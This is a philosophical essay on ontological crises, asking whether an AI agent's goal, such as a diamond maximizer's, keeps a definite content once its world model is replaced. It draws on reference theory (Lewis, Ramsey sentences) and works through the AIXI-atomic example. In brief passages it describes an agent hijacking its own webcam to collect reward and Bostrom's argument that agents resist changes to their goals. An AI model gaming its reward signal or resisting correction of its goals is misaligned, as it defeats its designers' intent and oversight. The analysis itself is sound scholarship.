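# Does a goal keep a definite content when the agent's world model is replaced?

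## Goals, world models and what it means to replace one

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for the states the agent prefers. The agent predicts which states its actions would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

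Those states are part of the agent's own description of the world, which changes as the agent learns. A nineteenth-century chemist could set out to collect carbon with no idea that atoms have nuclei. A machine that began with a goal in the chemist's terms and then adopted modern physics would need some way to tell which states of the new physics contain a lot of carbon. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis, because the agent's original goal "may not be well-defined" in the new terms. The philosophical question is whether any fact settles what the goal is about after the change.

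### Models, ontologies and primitives

"World model" is a loose term. Zhu (2026) complains of this in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* and defines the term broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Here it refers more narrowly to the representation an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions.

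Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make this narrower sense exact for a simple class of environments. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state and action a probability P of moving to each other state. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities with a bounded error. Their theorem concerns agents that can handle goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and that succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. For any such agent, the pattern of its choices alone determines an estimate of each P whose error is at most

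√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound is 0.1 for a transition with probability one half and a flawless agent (δ = 0) that can handle 51 sub-goals in a row. The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state, because their choices give no useful information about P. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

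So a capable agent must have a world model, and the model's guaranteed accuracy rises with the length of the goals the agent can handle. But the theorem takes the list of states as given. It covers how well the agent predicts transitions between those states, but not what happens when the list is replaced.

An ontology supplies that list of the kinds of things and states that a world model treats as existing. Some items on it are primitives, which the model does not build from anything else. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a study of how beliefs should change when a person thinks of new possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson use a formal counterpart called "basic propositions". These are simple facts such as "the film is French", from which the agent builds every other proposition using "and", "or" and "not". Changing the basic propositions changes the whole space of possibilities.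 Steele and Stefánsson conclude that growth in awareness is best understood as replacing the old space with a new one, even when the agent seems only to have added a detail. "Replacing" a model has the same sense here, so it covers small revisions as well as revolutions in physics.

The agent's utility function takes states of the old model as inputs, so applying it to a state of the new model is a type error. The agent could still score new states using a translation map φ, which assigns to each new state an old state or a probability distribution over old states. Whether the goal keeps a definite content then depends on whether one such map is the right one.

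### Diamonds and paperclips

One of the two stock examples is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary machine from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend). *Diamond maximizer* poses the task of specifying a program that, with vast but finite computing power, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound (joined by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. Utility is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bound in this way. The goal is defined this precisely to set aside the complexity of human values and see which difficulties remain.

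*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits the older example, the paperclip maximizer, to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. Paperclips are in one respect a harder case than diamond, because they are artefacts with no chemical formula to define them. Even today, it is unclear whether a bent wire too small to hold paper is a paperclip.

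The definition of diamond in terms of protons comes from the designers' physics, and the agent may have no such definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and who build a machine that learns its physics from them. The machine stores each atom as a token with a whole number for its type, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens. Carbon is therefore a primitive for this machine, and diamond is defined in terms of carbon. The "6" is only a label that nothing in the machine connects with protons.

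Some agents avoid this problem. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes a reward signal that arrives through its inputs, and the format of those inputs stays the same however its picture of the world changes. But such an agent has no goal concerning diamonds. If its designers rewarded it for images of diamonds, according to Arbital, it could get the most reward by seizing control of its own webcam and showing itself pictures. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory for the same reason, since people build machines to bring about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

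### Four kinds of change

*Finer division of the same states.* Steele and Stefánsson describe someone choosing whether to go to a film that may be French or German and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. The person then realises that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow, and the four become eight. Each new state lies inside exactly one old state, which gives a translation map from new to old. For example, "hard French thriller" maps to "French thriller". All the old terms keep their meaning. The old utilities may still need revising, because this person turns out to enjoy easy dialogue more, and the old function assigned both versions the same utility.

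*Analysis into parts.* The machine with the type-6 tokens learns that atoms consist of nuclei and electrons. Its new model has no carbon tokens, only protons, neutrons and electrons in various arrangements. To a human physicist, it seems obvious that the old carbon tokens correspond to nuclei with six protons, together with their electrons. Arbital calls the task of getting an agent to make this connection the utility rebinding problem, and treats it as open.

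Analysis can also disturb a goal whose term is defined through other terms. In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its classical physics defines temperature by the movement of atoms. In its new quantum physics, atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so the definition no longer has a basis in the model. Such cases can also arise without new physics. A realistic machine would think of wings when designing an aircraft and of atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, a more efficient way of representing diamonds will probably upset the machine's goal long before any discovery about matter does.

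*Division of one kind into two.* Once the machine knows about neutrons, it can see that what it called carbon comes in several forms. Carbon-14 makes the same chemical bonds as the common carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons and weighs more. Formally this is another finer division of states, but this one divides the goal term itself, so "carbon" might now cover both forms or only the common one. The designers' definition would answer the question because it includes "any number of neutrons", but the type-6 machine contains no such clause. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which arises because the category was formed around whole human minds and a chimpanzee has only some of their parts.

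In *removal*, the new model contains nothing that the old term could plausibly name. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a machine built to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven, which then discovers that there are no souls. Philosophers of science have long discussed the line between analysis and removal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light, which physicists still accept but now identify with electromagnetic radiation, with demons, which have no counterpart in any modern theory of mental disorder. Writing about mental states in 1960, W. V. O. Quine doubted that the line marks a real difference. He saw no reason to prefer calling the physical account a theory of pain over calling it a repudiation of pain. If he was right, and the same holds for goal terms, whether a goal has survived would sometimes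 depend only on how we choose to describe the change.

### Indeterminacy and its neighbours

Suppose the type-6 machine has learned about isotopes, and its goal term "carbon" might refer either to all nuclei with six protons or only to those that also have six neutrons. The term is indeterminate if no fact makes it refer to one rather than the other. In that case, even a complete record of how the machine was built, what it had learned and how it had behaved would be consistent with both readings.

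Uncertainty is a different condition. A machine that cannot tell a diamond from a piece of glass is uncertain, and a better instrument would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes a question whose answer we cannot yet find from a question that is itself incomplete. Some murder inquiries stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have distinct fingerprints. The question of who was guilty had an answer even before that discovery, but no similar discovery would establish the minimum number of grains in a heap.

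The heap is an example of vagueness, which is closely related to indeterminacy because on many accounts it too involves the absence of a fact. "Tall" is vague because there are borderline cases, such as a man 1.8 metres tall, between the people who are clearly tall and those who clearly aren't. The two candidates for "carbon" have sharp boundaries, because protons and neutrons come in whole numbers, but no fact selects one candidate over the other. A goal can be both indeterminate and vague. "Covalently bound" is presumably vague as well, because atoms can be partway to forming a bond.

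Ordinary ambiguity is easier to resolve. "Child" can mean offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can say which they meant because they already knew both meanings. The nineteenth-century chemist who said "carbon" did not have two meanings to choose between.

Indeterminacy also differs from a change of goal. If somebody edits an agent's code so that it makes graphite instead of diamonds, the agent has changed from one definite goal to another. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents have a reason to resist such changes, because an agent that keeps its present goals will probably do more to achieve them in the future. He allows exceptions, as when an agent adopts a new goal so that others will trust it. A footnote mentions a separate case, in which an agent changes its ontology and rewrites the representation of its goal to fit the new ontology. That rewriting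 preserves the goal only if the old representation had a content for the new representation to match.

Stipulation blurs the distinction. Suppose someone is asked whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, and answers by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that person has changed the topic to one that merely sounds the same. An agent that stipulated what "carbon" refers to could be accused of doing the same.

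### Reference, behaviour and design

Discussions of ontological crises tend to conflate what a goal refers to with what the agent will do and how a designer could ensure the intended result. The subject here is reference, and behaviour and design matter only where they provide evidence about it.

An agent's behaviour can be definite even when what its goal refers to is in dispute. Arbital describes a version of AIXI that can consider only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Given the results of quantum experiments, it would settle on the simplest such hypothesis that fits them, which is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximize diamond in the supposed universe outside the simulation. Its program determines what it would do, though the resulting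 behaviour is hard to predict. The agent can be described either as giving no probability to universes made of quarks or as being indifferent to everything that happens in them. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour, so observing the agent cannot settle which is correct.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that designers write the goal as a set of specifications that will match the right objects in whatever model the agent learns. Arbital considers having the agent ask its programmers in doubtful cases, but notes that the agent would then have to find the programmers in its new model ("all I can find in this universe are quantum fields"). A commenter on the Arbital article thinks the whole problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to tie words by hand to items in a fixed ontology. The commenter argues that whatever mechanism first taught the agent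 what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics.

That may be sound engineering, but it does not show that the relearned term refers to what the old one did, since the same procedure applied to a new model might produce a new concept under the old name. A designer could also succeed even if the term had no determinate referent. For example, natural carbon contains only traces of carbon-14, so a diamond factory would run in almost the same way whether or not "diamond" included carbon-14.

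### The orthogonality thesis

The question of reference bears on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

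Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is only that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, since that goal is tractable. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to earn the money, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason at least as well. Some goals fail the test, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The thesis does not require every design to suit every goal, and Yudkowsky notes that AIXI could not easily be made to care about diamonds.

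Both authors treat a final goal as something that can stay the same while intelligence varies. An agent that gets better at prediction does so partly by acquiring better world models. If adopting a better model left the goal without definite content, "the same goal with more intelligence" would not describe any definite agent.

This worry about reference differs from the usual objection that intelligence and values cannot be separated, because it arises even if that objection fails. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives one version of the usual objection. It rejects the thesis on the ground that evolved intelligence is value-laden, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

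The dissolution thesis holds that a goal becomes undefined once its terms stop being primitives of the agent's world model. It generalises the worry behind Tegmark's example of the souls. The opposing best-fit view holds that there is always a best mapping between the old and new models, and that this mapping carries the goal over. This view would justify the general use of procedures like the one de Blanc tried on small models.

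## The argument that a goal can become undefined

Tegmark, a physicist, doubted the common assumption in writing about AI that a machine will keep its original goal as it grows more intelligent. He accepted that an agent with almost any goal has an incentive to keep that goal and to improve its world model, since better predictions help it act. But these incentives can conflict, because a better model may change the agent's understanding of reality so much that its old goals turn out to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

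In Tegmark's example, a machine must maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. It then reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and their consciousness, finds no souls in it, and has no obvious next step. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal that we state in terms of our current understanding of the world, such as "maximize the meaningfulness of human life."

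He also argues from human psychology. People often change their goals as they grow up, and they use contraception to frustrate the goal of reproduction that evolution, in a manner of speaking, gave them. A machine that understood itself might find its programmed goal just as banal. In these cases, though, the agent drops a goal whose content is clear, since people know what having as many children as possible would involve. The example of the souls is different because it concerns whether the goal still has any content.

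*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) assesses four criticisms of that framework, including "Tegmark's physics challenge". The framework combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The other three criticisms concern self-referential contradictions, the possibility of objective moral facts, and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström concludes that the four criticisms raise questions about how far the framework applies and justify some caution about predictions derived from it, but are "far from conclusive". That seems fair to Tegmark's essay, which generalises from a single vivid example.

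In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström defends Bostrom's view that agents will tend to keep their goals. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead would still judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce. He suggests that people may be flexible about their goals because they don't clearly understand what their final goals are. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström add that even a machine that rewrites its goal under threat does so only if it expects a better result according to its current utility function.

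This reasoning does not answer Tegmark's worry, because it assumes that the current utility function can score the outcomes the agent now foresees. Suppose the agent's new model has no item called "paperclip" and the agent must decide what the word now refers to. It cannot choose the interpretation that would lead to the most paperclips, because it would need an interpretation before it could count them.

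### Goals stated in physical quantities

Tegmark accepts that limited goals, such as winning a game of chess, can be defined, but he doubts that anyone can define a goal for the whole future of the universe. Quantum effects aside, he says, such a goal would have to specify how all the particles should be arranged at the end of time, and physics may not include an end of time. A function that measured the "goodness" of each arrangement would have to score more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of them. Most of these arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences are little help in scoring them.

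He allows that some functions of particle arrangements have rigorous definitions. One is entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which a closed physical system tends to maximize without any help. Maximum entropy would leave the universe uniform and unchanging, so nobody would want a machine to aim for it. Tegmark lists five other quantities that are probably definable in the same way:

- the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, "say humans or E-Coli"
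- "causal entropy", a stand-in for future opportunities that Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as the hallmark of intelligence
- the machine's own ability to predict the future
- the computational capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies with a quantity called integrated information

He concludes that, of the goals anyone could currently program, only those expressed in physical quantities alone are guaranteed to stay well defined as the machine becomes more intelligent. He doubts that any of these goals is desirable, since none guarantees that humanity survives.

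"Guaranteed" is too strong, because physical quantities belong to physical theories, and physicists replace those too. De Blanc's agent with a goal about temperature has this problem. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and that something else may underlie them. A goal about particle arrangements requires that particles exist. Entropy has a further problem, since the version Tegmark mentions is coarse-grained, meaning that physicists calculate it after deciding which microscopic differences to ignore.

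The bacterium on the list matters more, because it qualifies even though no physicist treats *E. coli* as a primitive of physics. Tegmark includes it because he expects that someone could define it as a certain class of particle arrangements. Diamond meets that standard more easily, since its definition needs only nuclei, electrons and bonds. The dissolution thesis sets a much stricter standard, under which a goal is lost as soon as its terms stop being primitives. Tegmark's essay therefore supports the thesis less than it first seems to.

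Even his standard of rigorous definability may be too demanding as a test of whether a goal has content. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives a related reason to expect people to specify their values imperfectly: the concepts they care about depend on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics, and therefore hard to capture formally. But a concept can be hard to formalize and still have definite content. Cats exist, and a machine could have the definite goal of feeding them even though nobody can write down which arrangements of particles are cats.

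### A reconstruction in four steps

An argument for the full dissolution thesis needs more steps than Tegmark provides. One version goes as follows:

1. The goal uses the primitives of the agent's old world model.
2. The better model lacks those primitives.
3. If the better model lacks something, the old term for it has no referent.
4. A goal whose terms have no referent ranks no outcome above any other.

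It would follow that the goal no longer ranks any outcomes, and in that sense is undefined.

The claim that goals use primitives is rarely true as it stands. In the machine that stores atoms as numbered tokens, carbon is a primitive, but diamond is a compound notion. If the claim also allows terms that the designers define through primitives, it fits agents with hand-written utility functions. It fits people less well, because their goals draw on many parts of their picture of the world, and a discovery may affect only some of those parts. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes a devout Christian who loses her faith and goes on helping the poor, now for reasons of common decency. She has lost the religious justification for that goal, but her new model still includes the poor. A goal of pleasing God would be harder to keep, because her new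 model no longer includes God.

The more serious problem is that "lacks" has two senses here. A model might lack carbon as a primitive but still contain it as a combination of other things, as nuclear physics does. Or it might contain nothing that the word could name, as is the case for "soul" in the machine's final science. Nuclear physics lacks carbon only in the first sense, and it does not follow that "carbon" refers to nothing. The step to "no referent" is plausible when a model lacks something in the second sense. So the argument may well work for souls, but it fails for diamonds.

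Philosophers call the analysis of carbon into parts a reduction. Nuclear physicists discovered what the carbon in pencils consists of, and pencils still contain carbon. Philosophers call the removal of souls an elimination, and chemists likewise eliminated phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. The two may be hard to tell apart in some cases, as Quine argued about pain, but a few hard cases would not make every reduction an elimination.

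Pärnpuu makes a similar distinction for machines. Some changes, such as the move from atomic to subatomic theory, alter only a model's granularity, meaning how much detail it gives about the same environment. "Warrantless goals", by contrast, turn out to have been unfounded. His example is a machine told to find his sister, when he has no sister. The machine's ontology doesn't change, because it still believes that sisters exist and has only learned that Pärnpuu doesn't have one. A goal can therefore lose its object through an ordinary factual discovery. The instruction to find the sister was never unclear, since anyone could say what would have counted as carrying it out.

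People can easily mistake reduction for elimination, even when thinking about themselves. Arbital discusses someone who learns that people are collections of atoms and concludes that the universe has no room for love or even for persons. On this account, the person's desires evolved to respond to the brain's built-in way of representing other people. A mental picture of atoms does not trigger those desires, so the person feels that nothing of value is there. But a description of atoms can include a friend even if the person does not recognise the friend in it.

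### Models with several levels

A realistic agent of the kind Arbital describes has a world model with several levels, rather than the single list of fundamental items assumed so far. It thinks of wings for some tasks and atoms for others. Such an agent could adopt nuclear physics and keep its carbon tokens by adding a lower level that describes what carbon is made of.

Arbital suggests half adders as a possible test case. A half adder is a small circuit that takes two binary digits and produces their sum and a carry digit. Suppose an agent's model treats half adders as indivisible boxes, and its goal is to have as many working ones as possible. It opens a box and finds two logic gates, one for the sum and one for the carry. The half adder is no longer a primitive, but the number of half adders has not changed. The agent may later find a box that does the same job with five gates of another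 type. That box presumably counts too, because the agent identified half adders by what they do. In this example, the agent can use the higher level to determine which arrangements at the lower level matter.

Carbon is harder because the agent may never have settled whether it identified carbon by chemical behaviour, by weight or by something else. Also, when Arbital's article appeared, nobody had proposed a formal account of how to assign probabilities over maps with several levels, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Lacking such an account makes these agents hard to build, but it is not evidence that their goals lack referents.

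Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questions the single fundamental level more directly in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues against what he calls the reductive utility view. On that view, a utility function assigns a number to each complete state of the universe as the best physics describes it, and preferences about anything else, such as human welfare, follow from those numbers. If a new theory replaces that physics, the function loses its inputs. Demski proposes that preferences instead attach to events the agent can describe in its own vocabulary, such as "the factory makes ten diamonds", so the agent needs no function over fundamental states.

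He takes the mathematics from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Each event has a probability P and a desirability D, which indicates how good it would be for the agent to learn that the event is true. If A and B cannot both happen, the numbers must satisfy

D(A or B) = ( P(A)·D(A) + P(B)·D(B) ) / ( P(A) + P(B) ).

Suppose that "ten diamonds" has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and "two diamonds" has probability 0.1 and desirability 2. The desirability of "ten diamonds or two" must be (3 + 0.2)/0.4 = 8. The calculation uses no facts about what diamonds are made of, so an agent could perform it both before and after learning about nuclei.

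This removes one reason for thinking that a change in physics destroys a goal, but it does not determine how the agent should value distinctions it could not draw before. Suppose the agent learns about isotopes and divides "ten diamonds" into "ten diamonds without carbon-14", with probability 0.2, and "ten diamonds with some carbon-14", with probability 0.1. The old desirability of 10 requires only that 0.2 times the first value plus 0.1 times the second equal 3. Values of 10 and 10 satisfy this, and so do 15 and 0, which place no value on diamonds that contain carbon-14. Both valuations give the same desirability to every event the agent could describe earlier. But if the two probabilities were reversed, the desirability of "ten diamonds" would still be 10 under the first valuation and only 5 under the second.

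Elimination causes a different problem. The formula divides by probability, so the desirability of an event with probability zero is undefined. If an agent became certain that souls do not exist, the desirability of "a soul reaches heaven" would be undefined for it. Demski's proposal works best where the old vocabulary still describes things that might happen, as it does with carbon.

### Three meanings of "undefined"

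The last step in the reconstructed argument was that a goal without a referent ranks no outcomes. Whether this is true depends on which of three failures "undefined" describes.

*The function has no value on the new states.* This is what de Blanc meant when he said that a goal may not be well defined in new terms. A utility function over arrangements of carbon tokens gives no number for an arrangement of quarks, just as a shop's price list gives no price for mangoes if the shop has never sold them. Depending on its programming, a machine might then stop with an error message or use a default value of zero, which would be like charging nothing for the mangoes. But the missing price does not settle whether there is a right price for mangoes. A translation map φ would supply values for the new states, and if some fact made one such map correct, the goal would have had a definite content all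 along, and the agent would only have to work out what it was.

*The term is empty and every outcome scores the same.* A function that counts souls in heaven is well defined even if there are no souls, because it gives every world without souls a value of zero. If the machine is certain that there are no souls, all its actions have the same expected utility, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer any of them. The fourth step is true in this case, although "pointless" would describe the goal better than "undefined".

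Certainty makes a large difference here. Suppose the machine still gives a probability p to the existence of souls, and an action would send an expected S souls to heaven if they exist. The expected utility of the action is

p·S + (1 − p)·0 = p·S.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change their order. With p at one in a billion, an action for which S is 1,000 still scores higher than one for which S is 400 (0.000001 against 0.0000004). A machine with no other goal would therefore choose as it would if it were certain that souls exist. Tegmark asks what the machine would do next, and on this account it might carry on promoting church attendance. It might also do something stranger, because the only worlds that now affect its choice are those that contain souls and also produce all the evidence against them, and church attendance may not help anyone there. If the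 machine gave even slight weight to something more likely to exist, that other goal could easily dominate its choices.

*Several referents compete.* Take the two candidates for "carbon" that isotopes create, and three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Tonnes of carbon-12 diamond | Tonnes of carbon-14 diamond | Score if only carbon-12 counts | Score if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
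| B | 90 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The two candidates disagree about whether A is better than B, but both give the function a value and rank some outcomes above others. If no fact favours either candidate, no fact settles which of A and B the goal ranks higher. Of the three failures, only this one is indeterminacy. It is limited, because both candidates rank C last, so an agent with this goal would have good reason to avoid C whatever "carbon" refers to.

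The dissolution thesis seems plausible partly because it moves between these meanings. A utility function often needs an extension when the model changes, and "soul" probably is empty, but neither fact shows that "diamond" has competing referents or that it has none. A term can also stop being primitive without gaining competing referents, as the half adder did when it kept a single obvious counterpart. Tegmark's other example, the meaningfulness of human life, might have competing referents, but disagreement about what makes a life meaningful long predates AI.

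### The agent that wants fundamental carbon

AIXI-atomic is Arbital's name for the version of AIXI that can consider only classical atoms. It looks like a good example of a goal that has come apart, so it is worth going through how it works. Arbital imagines a universe like ours except that it contains one computer of unlimited power, which nothing outside can damage, and runs the agent on that computer. The agent works as follows:

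1. It considers every hypothesis that represents the universe as a system of classical atoms, up to a fixed limit on the length and running time of the program that simulates it.
2. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability, which is its probability before any evidence.
3. It uses a fixed rule to turn simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into a prediction of the data that its real webcam will send.
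4. It compares the predictions with the data and adjusts the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses that predicted well gain at the expense of the others.
5. For each available action, it counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms in each hypothetical future, weights the counts by probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected total over some finite period.

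Classical physics fails even for some familiar phenomena. For example, it predicts that a hot object will give off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light. Arbital therefore supposes that the designers have added rules to cover everything they had observed when they built the agent. At first, the agent's best hypothesis is an ordinary world of atoms, and it would presumably start turning coal into diamond as intended.

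The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. Suppose for simplicity that it has only two hypotheses. The first is the ordinary atomic world, with a prior probability of 0.999999. The second is an atomic world containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives, with a prior of 0.000001. If the results had a probability of one in a trillion under the first hypothesis and one half under the second, the odds after the update are about 500,000 to 1 in favour of the second. The update can't lead the agent to believe in quarks, because it has no hypothesis about them.

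The count in the fifth step now gives very different results. On the agent's best hypothesis, a diamond in front of the webcam is data inside the enormous computer and adds nothing to the total, because the utility function counts only the atoms of the outer universe. Making more diamonds in a laboratory is worthwhile only if it leads to more diamond outside the simulation. If the agent thought someone had built the computer, it might try to influence them.

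An observer who accepts quantum physics would say that the agent is acting for the sake of wildly improbable worlds. Arbital's comparison with a second agent, which accepts quantum physics but is indifferent between universes made of quarks, rests on the same arithmetic as the case of souls. Let q be the probability that the second agent gives to universes of quarks, let c be their constant utility, and let V be the amount of diamond that an action would be expected to produce in universes with fundamental carbon. The action's expected utility is

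q·c + (1 − q)·V.

The agent cannot affect q or c, so it chooses the action with the highest V even if q is 0.999999. If the two agents assign the same relative probabilities to the universes with fundamental carbon, they will always make the same choices.

Both agents have a definite goal. The utility function assigns a number to every universe that either agent considers, and every action has an expected value. The meaning of "carbon" is unambiguous, because the function counts only fundamental carbon atoms. The behaviour seems mad to us because we, like the designers, were thinking of the material in pencils and diamonds. The designers gave the agent a different goal from the one they had in mind.

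AIXI-atomic never replaces its world model, so we can learn only a limited amount from it about agents that do. Its designers fixed the list of hypotheses permanently, which kept the utility function defined on everything the agent could believe but meant the agent could never believe in nuclei. The comparison agent does believe in them, but its goal is definite because Arbital stipulates how it values universes made of quarks. The machine with the numbered tokens has no such stipulation. When it learns nuclear physics, its old code is equally consistent with wanting only fundamental carbon and with wanting whatever carbon turns out to be, so any fact that favours one of these must come from outside the code, such as from the machine's history or its earlier use of the term.

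## How scientific terms keep or lose their referents

The facts outside the machine's code include what it believed about carbon, which samples it handled and what it used the word "carbon" for. Philosophers disagree about which of these kinds of facts determine what a word refers to. They have tested their theories largely on the history of science, because scientists have often replaced their model of the world while keeping some of the old words.

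Physicists kept the word "electron" through major changes in theory. Hao writes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that early experimenters thought an electron always had a definite position and momentum, and a fixed mass and charge. Quantum mechanics contradicts the belief about position and momentum, and quantum field theory complicates the belief about mass and charge. Physicists still say that those experimenters found electrons but were wrong about some of their properties.

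Chemists no longer use the term "phlogiston" to explain burning. Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* describes how eighteenth-century chemists used it. They held that wood and metals contain phlogiston, which wood gives off when it burns and a metal gives off when heat turns it into a powder, its calx. In their view, a fire in a closed vessel goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and heating the calx with charcoal, a rich source of phlogiston, turns it back into metal. Chemists now explain the same events by oxygen, which moves in the opposite direction, from the air into the metal, and they say that phlogiston never existed.

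The type-6 machine defines diamond in terms of carbon. Whether its goal keeps a definite content therefore depends on whether "carbon" keeps its referent in the new world model, as "electron" did when physical theories changed, or loses it, as "phlogiston" did.

### Reference by description

On a description theory, speakers associate a description with a term, and the term refers to whatever fits the description uniquely or best. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) adds that the term refers to nothing if nothing comes close to fitting. Chemists described phlogiston as something that leaves a metal as it turns into calx. Nothing does, so the theory correctly implies that "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

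Unfortunately, a strict version of the theory also implies that "electron" refers to nothing, since nothing has a definite position and momentum at all times. The same goes for "atom" if the description includes the word's Greek meaning, "uncuttable". The philosopher Hilary Putnam worried that, on this theory, hardly any theoretical term now in use would refer to anything, because better theories will probably replace the present ones.

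The dissolution thesis needs something like this strict theory. If the machine's description of carbon includes "has no parts", nothing in nuclear physics fits that description. Even then the thesis would be slightly wrong. Atoms always had parts, so the machine's goal would have lacked a referent from the start, and the new model would only have revealed this.

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, developed a more forgiving version. He divided a scientist's vocabulary into the terms that a new theory introduces and the terms that the scientist already understood. Suppose a chemist introduces "carbon" and "oxygen" together, in a theory with a single postulate: charcoal consists of carbon, air contains oxygen, and when charcoal burns the two combine to form the gas that turns limewater cloudy. All the other words are old. Replacing the two new names with variables gives a formula:

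T[x, y] stands for "charcoal consists of x, air contains y, and when charcoal burns, x combines with y to form the gas that turns limewater cloudy."

A pair of substances that makes the formula true is a realization of the theory. The Ramsey sentence, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised, says only that the theory has a realization:

∃x ∃y T[x, y].

The Ramsey sentence, which says that some pair realizes T, has the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original postulate but uses neither new word. To interpret the new words, Rudolf Carnap added a second sentence saying that if any pair realizes T, then carbon and oxygen do. Lewis turned this into definitions, in which carbon is the first member of the only pair that realizes T and oxygen is the second.

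Suppose the chemist then learns nuclear physics. This theory implies that charcoal consists of atoms with six protons, that air contains atoms with eight, and that no other pair of substances does what T requires. So, by the definition, carbon is the six-proton atoms. Philosophers had usually treated such an identity as an extra assumption that scientists adopt to simplify their theories. Lewis pointed out that it can follow from the new theory and the old definitions alone. One of his examples is a theory that describes which cells secrete hormones and which reactions the hormones regulate, but not what they consist of. Once biochemists learn that certain compounds do these things and that nothing else does, it follows that those compounds are the hormones.

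In this example, carbon keeps its referent although it is no longer a primitive. Nothing in the definition required it to be one.

Adding "and atoms of x have no parts" to the theory would leave it with no realization. Lewis allowed for this by letting a term name the nearest thing to a realization, if it is near enough. The six-proton atoms satisfy everything except the added clause, so they are a good candidate. Phlogiston theory, in his view, comes nowhere near being realized. But he gave no measure of nearness, and a machine that treated "no parts" as the most important fact about carbon might not count the six-proton atoms as near enough.

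A theory can also have more than one realization. Charcoal contains a little ash and a trace of carbon-14. If "consists of" tolerates small impurities like these, carbon-12 alone realizes T just as well as all six-proton atoms do. Carnap's sentence implies that "carbon" names one of these but doesn't determine which. Lewis saw only arbitrary ways to choose, and preferred to say that the terms of such a theory name nothing, though he thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid the situation. The more a machine believes about carbon, the less likely its theory is to have several realizations and the more likely it is to have none.

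His rule seems too strict in the case of the machine that discovers isotopes. The rule would leave "carbon" without a referent, even though the machine would turn ordinary coal into diamond under either candidate referent.

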